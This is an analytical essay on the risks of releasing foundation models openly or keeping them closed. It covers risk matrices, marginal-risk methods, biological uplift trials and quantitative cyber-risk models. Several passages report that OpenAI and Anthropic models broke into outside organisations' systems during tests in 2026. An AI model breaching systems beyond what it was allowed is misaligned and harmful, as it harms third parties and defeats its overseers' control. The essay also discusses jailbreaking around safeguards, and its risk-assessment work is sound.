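Suppose a developer has offered a model only through a query API, and now publishes the weights for anyone to download but keeps the training data secret. The model moves from level 2 to level 5. In IST's matrix, the risk of a race rises from low to high, and the risk of malicious use from low-medium to medium-high. The risks of capability overhang, compliance failure and loss of human oversight each rise from low to medium-high. The risk of bias falls from high to medium.

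When a model is released more openly, a bank can check more thoroughly whether it treats some customers worse than others, but a fraudster can also fine-tune a copy to impersonate the bank.

The colours rank the risks but do not show how far apart the steps are, so there is no sound way to add them up. The case against publishing may therefore be weaker than five ratings up and one down make it look. For example, if the colours count as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from low to high, the two most restrictive levels, level 0 (the closed model) and level 1 (the technical paper), both total 9. If they count as 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10, the closed model totals 11 and the paper 9. If they count as 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the closed model totals 10 and the paper 11. All three scales keep the colours in order, and nothing in Brammer's report favours one of them. The categories also overlap, which would distort the total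 on any scale.

Some release levels can be ranked without weighing one risk against another. Level 5 is rated at least as high as level 4 in every row, and level 6 at least as high as level 5. Full closure is rated no higher than either type of API in any row. But every move from an API to a download raises five ratings and lowers one, so the matrix alone cannot settle the choice that developers and governments argue about most. That choice depends on how much a reduction in bias is worth compared with, say, an increase in fraud. Many people would find that easy to decide, but the matrix does not include the weights they would use.

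### What the ratings leave out

The largest omission from Brammer's matrix is the model's capability. She wrote about highly capable models, but the matrix does not account for differences among them. Özcan and colleagues note that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. Size is a rough guide to capability. A small model that can barely hold a conversation should not get the same rating as one that can write working attack software just because their developers released them the same way.

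The matrix also omits severity. A medium-high rating for malicious use could mean many small thefts or a slight chance of a catastrophe, and these call for different responses. Nor does the matrix cover what other researchers call marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it.

Brammer left the benefits of access out of the matrix because her aim was to reduce harm. In her conclusion, she argues that most benefits are downstream and will take users, labs and regulators time and money to achieve, whereas many harms come from the models and labs themselves or can be caused by one person or a small group. This is a fair warning against assuming that benefits will arrive without effort, but a less convincing reason to discount them. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a model can also work alone, and some upstream risks, such as bias, are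 present whether or not the developer releases the weights.

A model's release level is also a poor guide to who can use it in practice. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) separate availability from accessibility, which depends on the cost of running a model, the skill needed to use it, and how well it suits the user's purpose, including the languages it handles. They estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on one's own hardware required at least $200,000 worth of chips, plus servers. OpenAI's GPT-4, a closed model, cost $10 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and needed no special equipment. The closed model may therefore have been much easier for an ordinary fraudster to use in early 2025.

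Solaiman and colleagues add that easy interfaces attract harmful users who lack technical skill, and cite phone and web apps that let people, including minors, make sexual images of others without their consent. Brammer reasons similarly about bias, rating a query API as high risk because its audience is so large. She rates it only low-medium for malicious use despite the same large audience, presumably because filters and monitoring stop much of the abuse. That may be true, but it depends on how good a particular company's filters are, which can't be judged from the level of access.

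High hardware costs only briefly limit who can use open-weight models, though. Hosting companies run them and sell access cheaply, and small models trained to imitate a large one may run on a personal computer. So a release at level 5 can soon lead to services that look like level 2, except that the original developer does not control them.

### Closed models that did damage

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during the companies' own tests. None of those models could be downloaded, and they belonged between levels 0 and 3 on IST's scale, where IST rates the risk of taking the human out of the loop as low.

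The ratings are defensible because they are relative, and "relatively low" does not mean negligible. Brammer was asking how the risk changes with access. If the same models had been available for download, people with worse intentions and no duty to report anything could have done more harm, whereas the developers could at least stop their tests. The fact that the known cases involve closed models also proves little, because nobody keeps central logs of what thousands of users do with downloaded copies. Showing that closed models are as risky as open ones would require comparing equally capable models under both conditions.

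The breaches do not overturn the order of the ratings in the row, but they show that a low rating was a bad guide to how much risk remained. Brammer's reasoning relies on the developer keeping control, and these developers had sole control of their models and still failed to contain them. Her gradient describes who has access to a model but leaves out the model's own access to the internet, other software or passwords, which may matter more when a model acts on its own. A fully closed model can harm strangers if it has broad access to a network, whereas an openly published one running on a disconnected laptop cannot attack anybody's servers. A matrix made today would need to rate both kinds of access.

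### The case that openness improves safety

Supporters of open models object to details of the ratings, but they also think wider access can itself reduce risk. In November 2024, after six weeks of preparatory work, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, arguing that openness allows independent scrutiny, lets many people develop and apply safeguards, and brings more cultures and languages into decisions about what counts as safe.

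The most concrete argument for openness is that it allows scrutiny. Researchers who can see inside a model can study how it produces an answer, and Google has published tools for doing this with its open Gemma models. Even partial access helps, because some standard measures of how well a safety filter works require the probabilities behind its decisions. François and colleagues note that closed services such as GPT-4 did not supply these. Openness also gives the builder of a product more control. A bank that runs its own copy of a model can test its safeguards and know that the developer will not change the model afterwards.

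François and colleagues draw support from cybersecurity, where the US government's cyber agency says most specialists think open security tools help defenders more than attackers. Brammer disagrees with the comparison. Programmers can often repair a software flaw once someone reports it, but she argues that many forms of AI misuse are harder and more expensive to defend against. A patch can't stop people from believing a fake video, for example. Much of the dispute depends on how easily defenders can respond, which is likely to vary by harm. The comparison works best for attacks on software, where defenders can use the same model to find and close weaknesses, and works badly for fake sexual images, where the victim has almost no defence.

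The workshop's evidence also has limits. Its organisers had already argued publicly for openness, and some co-authors work for Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which release or host open models, although others come from universities and civil society. The paper shows that openness makes certain kinds of research possible, but it does not measure how often that research leads to a correction or how many people then install the corrected model. François and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few safety tests for languages other than English and for images and sound, that defences for systems that act on their own are weak, and that the people most affected by AI have little say. They also acknowledge that closed models usually come with built-in filters, while those who build on open models have to assemble their own from tools that often do not work together.

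Neither side has shown that one level of access is safest for every model. The case for openness is strongest for models of modest ability, where scrutiny can do a lot of good and misuse can do only limited damage. It weakens as the worst possible misuse becomes more serious, because researchers may discover the danger only after many people have copies of the model.

### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, start from the model instead of the release option. They would have developers test what a model can do in specific dangerous scenarios and then open it only as far as the results justify. Most models could remain openly available. If a very capable model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could limit downloads to researchers whose identity and security it had checked. UK Biobank,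 which holds health data on volunteers, already screens researchers in a similar way. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without ever receiving its weights. If a model cannot be made safe enough for any of these options, Özcan and colleagues say the developer should not release it.

This corrects the matrix's main fault, because the model's capability now determines how much access people get. It also preserves most of the benefits that François and colleagues describe, since the restrictions would apply to few models. It is a better approach than a general rule for or against open weights.

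This approach depends on thresholds that did not exist when Özcan and colleagues wrote. They want the government-backed AI safety institutes to develop these thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry, but they admit that the institutes have different priorities. Until there is a common standard, one company's caution may achieve little. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues concede that those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but nobody had applied the same test of that risk to both.

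The middle tier is also weak in practice because a developer cannot stop approved users from passing on what they have downloaded. Solaiman called gating an unreliable technical barrier for this reason, though she thought it still made sharing harder. In 2022 the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first gave people access to a hosted version. One leak permanently moves a model from level 4 to level 5. Sandboxes are safer against leaks because the weights never leave them, but they cost money to run and limit what researchers can do.

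At the top of the scale, Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might never have access to the most capable models. This would concentrate power in the companies and governments that have access. Some danger would also remain, because developers would still test those models and use them in their own work, which is how the breaches of 2026 happened.

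## Comparing a model with what people could already do

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds compared with a world without it. Fraudsters wrote convincing scam emails before chatbots existed, and email services filter out many scams whoever wrote them, so a chatbot that drafts such emails may add less risk than it seems to. IST's matrix leaves out marginal risk.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a method for this comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They designed it for deliberate misuse of open-weight models and excluded scenarios in which an AI system seizes control by itself.

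The result depends heavily on the baseline the model is compared with. An earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers offered two baselines, closed models and older technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness in AI. An open-weight model that writes good scam emails saves a criminal a great deal of labour compared with typing them by hand, but it may add almost nothing if a closed chatbot will write the same emails for anyone who claims to be running a staff training course. Comparison with closed models can therefore make the added risk look smaller, which gives a company that wants to publish its weights a reason to prefer it.

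### Six steps and a worked case

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six steps from threat modelling, a routine exercise in computer security. One of the cases they worked through is non-consensual intimate imagery, specifically sexual pictures of real people made by digital alteration.

*Identify the threat.* The assessor names the misuse, the people likely to attempt it and their resources. In this case, those people are individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who make images of celebrities or of people they know. They have little money and often little skill, so what a government agency could do isn't relevant.

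Assessing the risk a model adds requires a description of the risk that already existed. For example, people used Photoshop to make sexualised images of women long before foundation models, and face-swapping software later made this easier. Users of a single Telegram bot generated more than 100,000 such images with these older techniques.

One step is to describe the existing defences, in this case against non-consensual intimate images. Social media platforms can take the images down, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates removals across several of them. Some open-source communities have tried to discourage people from using their tools to make such images. But the software runs on ordinary computers and had already spread widely, so most of the protection comes after someone has made the image.

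Open-weight image models add risk compared with both older software and closed models, so the choice of baseline matters little in this case. People can fine-tune an open-weight model on photographs of one particular person, and once somebody shares the fine-tuned version, others with no expertise can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Developers of closed models can enforce filters against requests for harmful images of real people, whereas users of open-weight models can get around them. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents with real victims.

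*One step is to assess how easily people can defend against the added risk.* New defences might cancel some of it out. The prospects for defence are poor in this case because many image models run on a phone or laptop, and nobody can realistically keep them out of circulation. But Kapoor and colleagues think it would be feasible to crack down on the distribution of versions tailored to make these images. Several legislatures have considered penalties, but anonymous and encrypted channels will make them hard to enforce.

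An assessment should state its uncertainties and assumptions. For example, better safeguards on future models would not stop people from misusing models they have already downloaded, and some users will move to smaller platforms if the large ones remove the images.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open-weight models add considerable risk of this harm. They reach the opposite conclusion about automated tools for finding security weaknesses. Attackers have had such tools for years, and a closed model can help them too, because its developer can hardly distinguish an attacker's request from a security engineer's. Defenders can also run the same models on their own systems. As of February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminal who had successfully used an open-weight model for this, and they assumed that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence.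 That assumption needs testing again after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026, even though those models were closed.

The steps do not produce a number, so two people could agree on every fact about intimate imagery and still disagree about whether "considerable" is the right word. The method is more useful for finding where to intervene. In this case it points to the sites that distribute the tailored versions rather than to the weights, which have already been released.

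Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The method does not weigh added risk against the benefits of openness, so it cannot be used alone to decide whether a developer should publish. It also covers only known kinds of misuse. It may show that model developers, hosting services and social media platforms need to act together, but not give any of them a reason to do so.

### How earlier studies scored

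Kapoor and colleagues then chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked how fully it covered the six steps. Only one, a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material by Thiel and colleagues, covered all six. Their baseline was that less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They also had evidence that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, and analysed why defences such as watermarks fell short.

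The other researchers mostly described the threat well but said much less about what the model added. Hazell (2023) studied personalised phishing emails but did not analyse how many the filters in email services and operating systems would stop. Musser (2023) showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. Kapoor and colleagues reply that propagandists probably spend more on running fake accounts and evading moderators than on writing. Gopal and colleagues (2023) examined whether published weights would help untrained people obtain pandemic viruses, but did not compare the model's answers with information already on the internet or consider controls on the sale of materials. Seger and colleagues (2023) warned that open models could help people create malware, but did not compare them with jailbroken closed models.

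These criticisms are fair, but they leave the added risk unknown rather than showing that it is low. Kapoor and colleagues make this point themselves, writing that an incomplete assessment is not necessarily flawed. Some of the studies were not designed to compare open models with anything. The scoring also puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a danger, and several of the paper's co-authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub. That burden of proof is reasonable for phishing, where mistakes cost money and filters can be improved later, but much harder to defend for a pandemic. Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety.

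### RAND's experiment with attack planners

Researchers can measure part of the added risk directly. They give one group of people a model and the internet, give another only the internet, and compare how well the groups perform a task related to the harm. Researchers call the improvement from the model "uplift". Most public debate about uplift concerns biological weapons.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, ran an early experiment of this kind at RAND with models from the summer of 2023. They recruited 12 teams of three researchers and assigned three teams to each of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, LLM A for one and LLM B for the other. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person,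 to write a plan of attack.

Experts in biology and security scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, so that strength in one could not make up for failure in the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gave it a combined score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

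The teams with a model averaged 3.30 points, compared with 3.52 for those without. With so few teams, a gap this small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully help someone plan a biological attack.

The experiment could have detected only a very large effect, since it compared eight teams with four others. A team's make-up also seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Two additional teams with little knowledge of biology or language models produced some of the worst plans despite having a model. A third additional team, skilled at jailbreaking, got the highest score, but its members learned their biology mainly by carefully reading published papers, and fewer experts scored their plan. LLM A also refused many questions, so the result reflects its safeguards as well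 as its knowledge. Someone with an open-weight model could remove such safeguards.

Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating this study and another from the same period as conclusive. RAND itself soon published a very different assessment of newer models, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users towards such weapons. Such examples can show that a model gives dangerous help, but measuring how much better its users would do than people with a search engine requires a comparison group. The 2024 experiment is now mainly of historical interest, as a design that later researchers could improve on.

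### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help people carry out laboratory work, rather than only plan it. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Neither group received training in the laboratory techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

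The main test was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four participants with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without models (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to a language model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The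 pooled estimate is useful, but it deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

So few participants finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

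The trial is good evidence that giving novices a chatbot in mid-2025 did not make most of them competent at virology. The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or avoid the police. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that the most capable models could do.

### Why the result does not settle the matter for newer models

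One reason is that some of the failures came from bad advice. When participants asked for help assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, later reviewed the transcripts. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they report that incorrect advice was frequent, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. They also show that the advice became more accurate from mid-2025 to 2026, and give an example in which a newer model picks the right DNA fragments and assembly method where an older one got both wrong. The 2025 result is therefore weaker evidence about current models. But the improvement does not show that today's novices would finish the sequence of lab tasks, because they would still have to carry out the advice correctly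 at the bench.

The second obstacle, hands-on skill, may be smaller than many people assume. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the planners had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the whole core sequence in the eight weeks.

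Novices also get less out of models than the models can provide. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based problems as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but models working alone often did better still. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading virologists averaged 22% on one test of laboratory troubleshooting, novices with models scored 28%, and recent models on their own scored between 55% and 61%.

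Models produced a fourfold gain on screen but no clear gain in the laboratory, which suggests that written tests overstate how much models help with physical work. It also suggests that uplift could grow without any improvement in the models' knowledge, if people became better at using them or if the software directed more of the work. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image to them, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

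No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public yet. For now, the range from 0.74 to 2.62 is best read as a measurement of an earlier generation of models used by ordinary students.

Even a precise measurement of uplift would not establish marginal risk, which also depends on whether someone wants to do the harm, can obtain the materials and can get past the defences. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years, and the median number of deaths was zero. A modest uplift therefore applies to very few attempts, but it is still a concern because one success could kill far more people than all those attacks together.

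### When each model is compared with the last

The laboratory trial compared models with the internet. A developer releasing a new model may prefer to compare it with models people can already use, and conclude that it adds little risk. Even if each such conclusion is correct, the small increases can add up to a total risk that nobody has assessed.

Suppose that without foundation models the chance of a major attack in any year would be 1%, and that every developer releases a model only if it raises the current chance by no more than a tenth. In the table, each release raises the chance by the full tenth. In the last column, defences also remove 5% of the risk after every release. All the figures are invented.

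| Releases so far | Increase from the latest release | Yearly chance, defences unchanged | Yearly chance, defences improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 6.7% | 2.4% |

After 20 releases, the yearly chance of an attack has risen nearly sevenfold, to 6.7%. Every developer has followed the rule, and nobody has had to decide whether that level of risk is acceptable.

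Competition can produce the same result in a single step. Two companies might each build a model that would double the risk if released, where releasing both would raise the risk no further than releasing one. Each company can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk as long as the other goes ahead. If both release their models, the risk doubles, but neither company's assessment shows an increase.

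Assessors could instead fix the baseline by comparing every new model with the internet as it was before language models, which would keep the total increase in risk visible across releases. But that baseline is becoming harder to reproduce. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries in search engines to create an internet-only group, and four of its 76 members still reported some use of AI tools. A fixed baseline can also mislead a developer about how much withholding its own model would reduce risk. If 19 similar models are already available, withholding the twentieth will not bring the chance of an attack back to 1%.

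It is better to match the baseline to the decision. To know what holding back one model would achieve, a developer has to compare that model with what is available today. A government that can set rules for every developer should look at the total increase in risk since a fixed date, because it can influence all the releases together. Kapoor and colleagues allow both comparisons, since they accept hypothetical baselines as well as the status quo. Publishing both figures would make it much harder to hide a large total increase in a series of small ones. A limit on total risk would go further, but someone would have to estimate that total.

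Another reply is that defences also change, which is why Kapoor and colleagues include the ease of defending among their steps. The last column of the table shows how much this could help, but it helps only if the defences are built. Spam filters improve all the time, while victims of fake sexual images have waited years for anything comparable. An assessor who counts on future defences should therefore say who will build them and by when.

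### How far open models trail closed ones

For someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the most relevant baseline is usually the best open-weight model already available, which is normally weaker than the best closed one. Özcan and colleagues report that in 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. By July 2025 they thought the gap had narrowed. DeepSeek had come close to the leading closed models, although Meta's Llama 4 had fallen short of expectations.

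This lag means that keeping a model closed often only delays the spread of a dangerous ability. If such an ability first appeared in a closed model in January 2027, and the 2024 range still held, an open-weight model would match it between June 2027 and November 2028. Defenders would barely have time to agree on a response by the earlier date, but by the later one they might be able to tighten controls on materials or repair vulnerable software. The 2024 range is too old to plan around, however, and a general estimate may be wrong for a particular harm. For example, an open-weight model could trail by a year in mathematics but by only a few months in writing phishing emails.

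The lag also affects what a developer gains by delaying a release. In mid-2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, citing safety. The delay protected people from very little if an equally capable model was already available for download. Otherwise, it postponed a change that OpenAI could not have reversed.

Closed models can also be an unsafe baseline. Kapoor and colleagues advise assessors to examine how well a closed model's safeguards work before assuming they reduce risk. In an experiment Zhang describes, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. But the developer of a closed model can still repair its filters or withdraw it, which lowers the baseline risk against which people judge the next release, whereas an open-weight release raises that baseline permanently.

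## Estimating likelihood and severity, and setting limits

Comparing a model with a baseline can show that the model adds risk, but not whether it adds too much. To decide that, a developer or regulator needs an estimate of the harm's likelihood and severity, and a limit to compare the estimate with. Aviation and nuclear regulators have worked this way for decades. For foundation models, such estimates are new and rough. One of the first detailed attempts concerns cyberattacks.

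### From a scenario to an amount of money

Assessors begin with a scenario that names an attacker, a target and a method, because "a model helps hackers" is too vague to put a number on. One such scenario is a gang that breaks into mid-sized firms through unpatched software, locks their files and demands a ransom. Police and security companies publish figures on these attacks, which assessors can use in their estimates.

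Assessors then break the scenario into steps, often using one of two diagrams that are standard in safety engineering. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a single failure and follows what could happen next, depending on which safeguards work. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the term "risk model" for any map of the routes from a cause to a harm. It also mentions causal maps, which can show more complex relationships between causes. Koessler and Schuett's earlier review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), covers causal maps too.

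With the steps in place, the arithmetic is simple:

expected yearly harm = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per successful attack

The figures in this example are invented. Criminals attack power companies 20 times a year, and a successful attack does $100 million of harm. To succeed, they have to get into the company's network, reach the machines that control the supply, and do damage before the staff react. Without a model, their chances at these steps are 25%, 20% and 20%, which multiply to 1%. With a model, the chances are 30%, 25% and 20%, which multiply to 1.5%. Expected harm therefore rises by half, from $20 million to $30 million a year, even though the model helps only modestly with two of the steps.

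An assessor has to estimate the chance of success at each step for attackers who have already completed the earlier steps. Gangs that get into a network are probably more skilled than average, so using the average gang's success rate for the next step would underestimate the risk.

If a regulator limits total expected harm to $25 million a year, the model fails, because the total is $30 million. If the same limit applies only to the expected harm that the model adds, the model passes, because it adds $10 million. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on the added risk. They want that risk measured in absolute terms, not as a percentage, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

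The number of attacks is the hardest of these figures to estimate. The table shows the results if it could be anywhere from 5 to 80.

| Attacks a year | Expected harm without the model | Expected harm with the model | Harm the model adds | Result against a $25 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 million | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | Passes on total and on added harm |
| 20 | $20 million | $30 million | $10 million | Fails on total, passes on added harm |
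| 80 | $80 million | $120 million | $40 million | Fails on total and on added harm |

The model exceeds the limit on total harm if there are more than 16 attacks a year, and the limit on added harm if there are more than 50. The decision therefore depends on the number of attacks, which criminals have good reason to hide. At 80 attacks a year, even a model that gave criminals no help would exceed the limit on total harm, because they cause $80 million of harm without it. This is a good reason to prefer a limit on added harm for a single developer, although many small additions can still add up to a large total.

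### Nine models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. SaferAI led the work, with co-authors from organisations including RAND, Cisco and the Alan Turing Institute. They argue that the usual practice of testing a model for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards if it has them doesn't measure the risk itself, so it can't show how much the safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are enough.

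For each scenario, the team estimated the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. They took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics. To keep the task manageable, they assumed that an attacker either succeeds or fails at each step and has to succeed at all of them. Where an attacker could try two independent routes, the team calculated the chance that at least one works. Routes with a 20% and a 10% chance of success give a 28% chance, which is the sum of the two minus the 2% chance that both work.

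One scenario they set out in full is a ransomware gang of about ten people with about $1 million in resources. It attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees, copies their data, locks their systems and demands money. The team estimated that if criminals got no real help from AI, there would be 10 such gangs, each making 200 attacks a year, and 6.4% of the attacks would succeed. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. Most of that is for recovery, and the rest is the average ransom, assuming 30% of victims pay. Multiplying these figures gives losses of about $102 million a year.

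The sources behind these figures often disagree. One security company reported an average ransom payment about four times another's. The number of gangs is even less certain. The team's best guess was 10, but they thought it could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40. Changing only that number from 1 to 40 raises the estimated yearly harm from about $10 million to about $410 million.

The team checked whether the result made sense. On their figures, each gang would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 per member before costs, which seems believable. If about 3,000 people work in the trade and all earned about as much, ransoms worldwide would total around $600 million. The research firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The totals are close enough to suggest that the estimate is roughly the right size, but the figure of 3,000 people is another guess.

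### Asking experts how much AI would help

To estimate the effect of AI, the team had to link a model's test results to its usefulness to a gang. They used two sets of 40 tasks. Cybench contains hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team ranked the tasks in each set by difficulty and selected five. They then asked experts how each figure in the ransomware scenario would change if a model could do a given task and all the easier ones.

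No formula converts such scores into risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes a direct link as desirable but uses expert judgement instead, as the nuclear industry does. The team collected these judgements using the Delphi method, a form of expert elicitation in which experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave their lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, their confidence that the true value lay within that range, and their reasons. Letting experts choose their own range tends to reduce overconfidence. Forecasters with strong track records then led an online discussion of the differences between their answers, after which the experts gave their final answers in private.

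The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about the chance of success at a step, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. One expert's figure was only a third of the estimate for a world without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same answer at every level of ability. An expert whose answers are far from everyone else's should also give a wider range, but the correlation between the distance and the width of the range averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08, so some of the outliers may have been too sure of themselves.

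This scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert and took weeks or months. For the other eight, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to play five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. The team could compare human and simulated experts only on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, since one model produced all their answers.

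### What the nine models showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated risk was higher with AI at its October 2025 level of ability than without AI. It rose most for phishing by amateurs, because models could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimate of the most likely number of gangs rose from 10 to about 12, and to about 18 if a model could do every task in both sets.

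Seven out of nine is weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole, because the team had left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a smaller pilot from the same line of work, found that the models of early 2025 helped attackers slightly and that a model able to complete all of Cybench would help them meaningfully.

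In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts' rationale was that clumsy AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the apparent reduction came from how their estimates expressed uncertainty. Where the estimate without AI had a long tail on one side, the estimates with AI often had a narrower, more symmetrical range, which lowered the average.

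The invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the most likely number of attacks a year is 20, the lowest is 5 and the highest is 80. Murray and colleagues estimate the average by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then dividing by six, which gives 27.5. If someone narrows the range to between 10 and 30 but leaves the most likely number at 20, the average falls to 20. The estimate of expected harm then drops by more than a quarter, although nothing about the criminals or the model has changed.

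Some of the team's assumptions make the risk look higher. The team left out any new defences. Because people still find ways around safeguards, it also assumed that attackers could use everything a model can do. It suggests that later versions should include the chance that an attacker gets access. In the invented example, if safeguards kept the model from half of the attackers, the added harm would fall from $10 million to $5 million, a change that tests of ability cannot measure.

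Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The scores are also a year old, but the experts gave estimates for harder tasks than any model could then complete, so the team can look up the effect of a better score without starting again. A more basic gap is that all nine scenarios begin with a human attacker, so none would cover the break-ins that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out during tests in 2026.

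### Limits on risk and limits on ability

Koessler and colleagues at GovAI distinguish two kinds of limit that a developer can set before it trains or releases a model. A risk threshold is a level of likelihood and severity above which the developer will not accept a risk. For example, the chance that criminals use a model to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold is an ability that triggers further safeguards, such as being able to guide someone through acquiring a biological weapon. (EU law also uses the amount of computing power that went into training, but Koessler and colleagues consider this suitable only as a first filter for models that need a closer look.)

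Capability thresholds are easier to apply than risk thresholds because developers can test what a model does. But a model's ability is only part of the risk, so a company that sets one capability threshold for hacking and another for biology may be accepting much more risk in one field than in the other without knowing it. With risk thresholds, the company can use the same unit for both fields, such as expected deaths, and see the difference. Risk thresholds also let developers choose the cheapest or most effective way to stay under the limit.

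Risk thresholds would be the better guide if risk estimates were reliable, but the estimates are not. So Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use risk models to work out which abilities would push the risk above that level, and then rely mainly on tests for those abilities.

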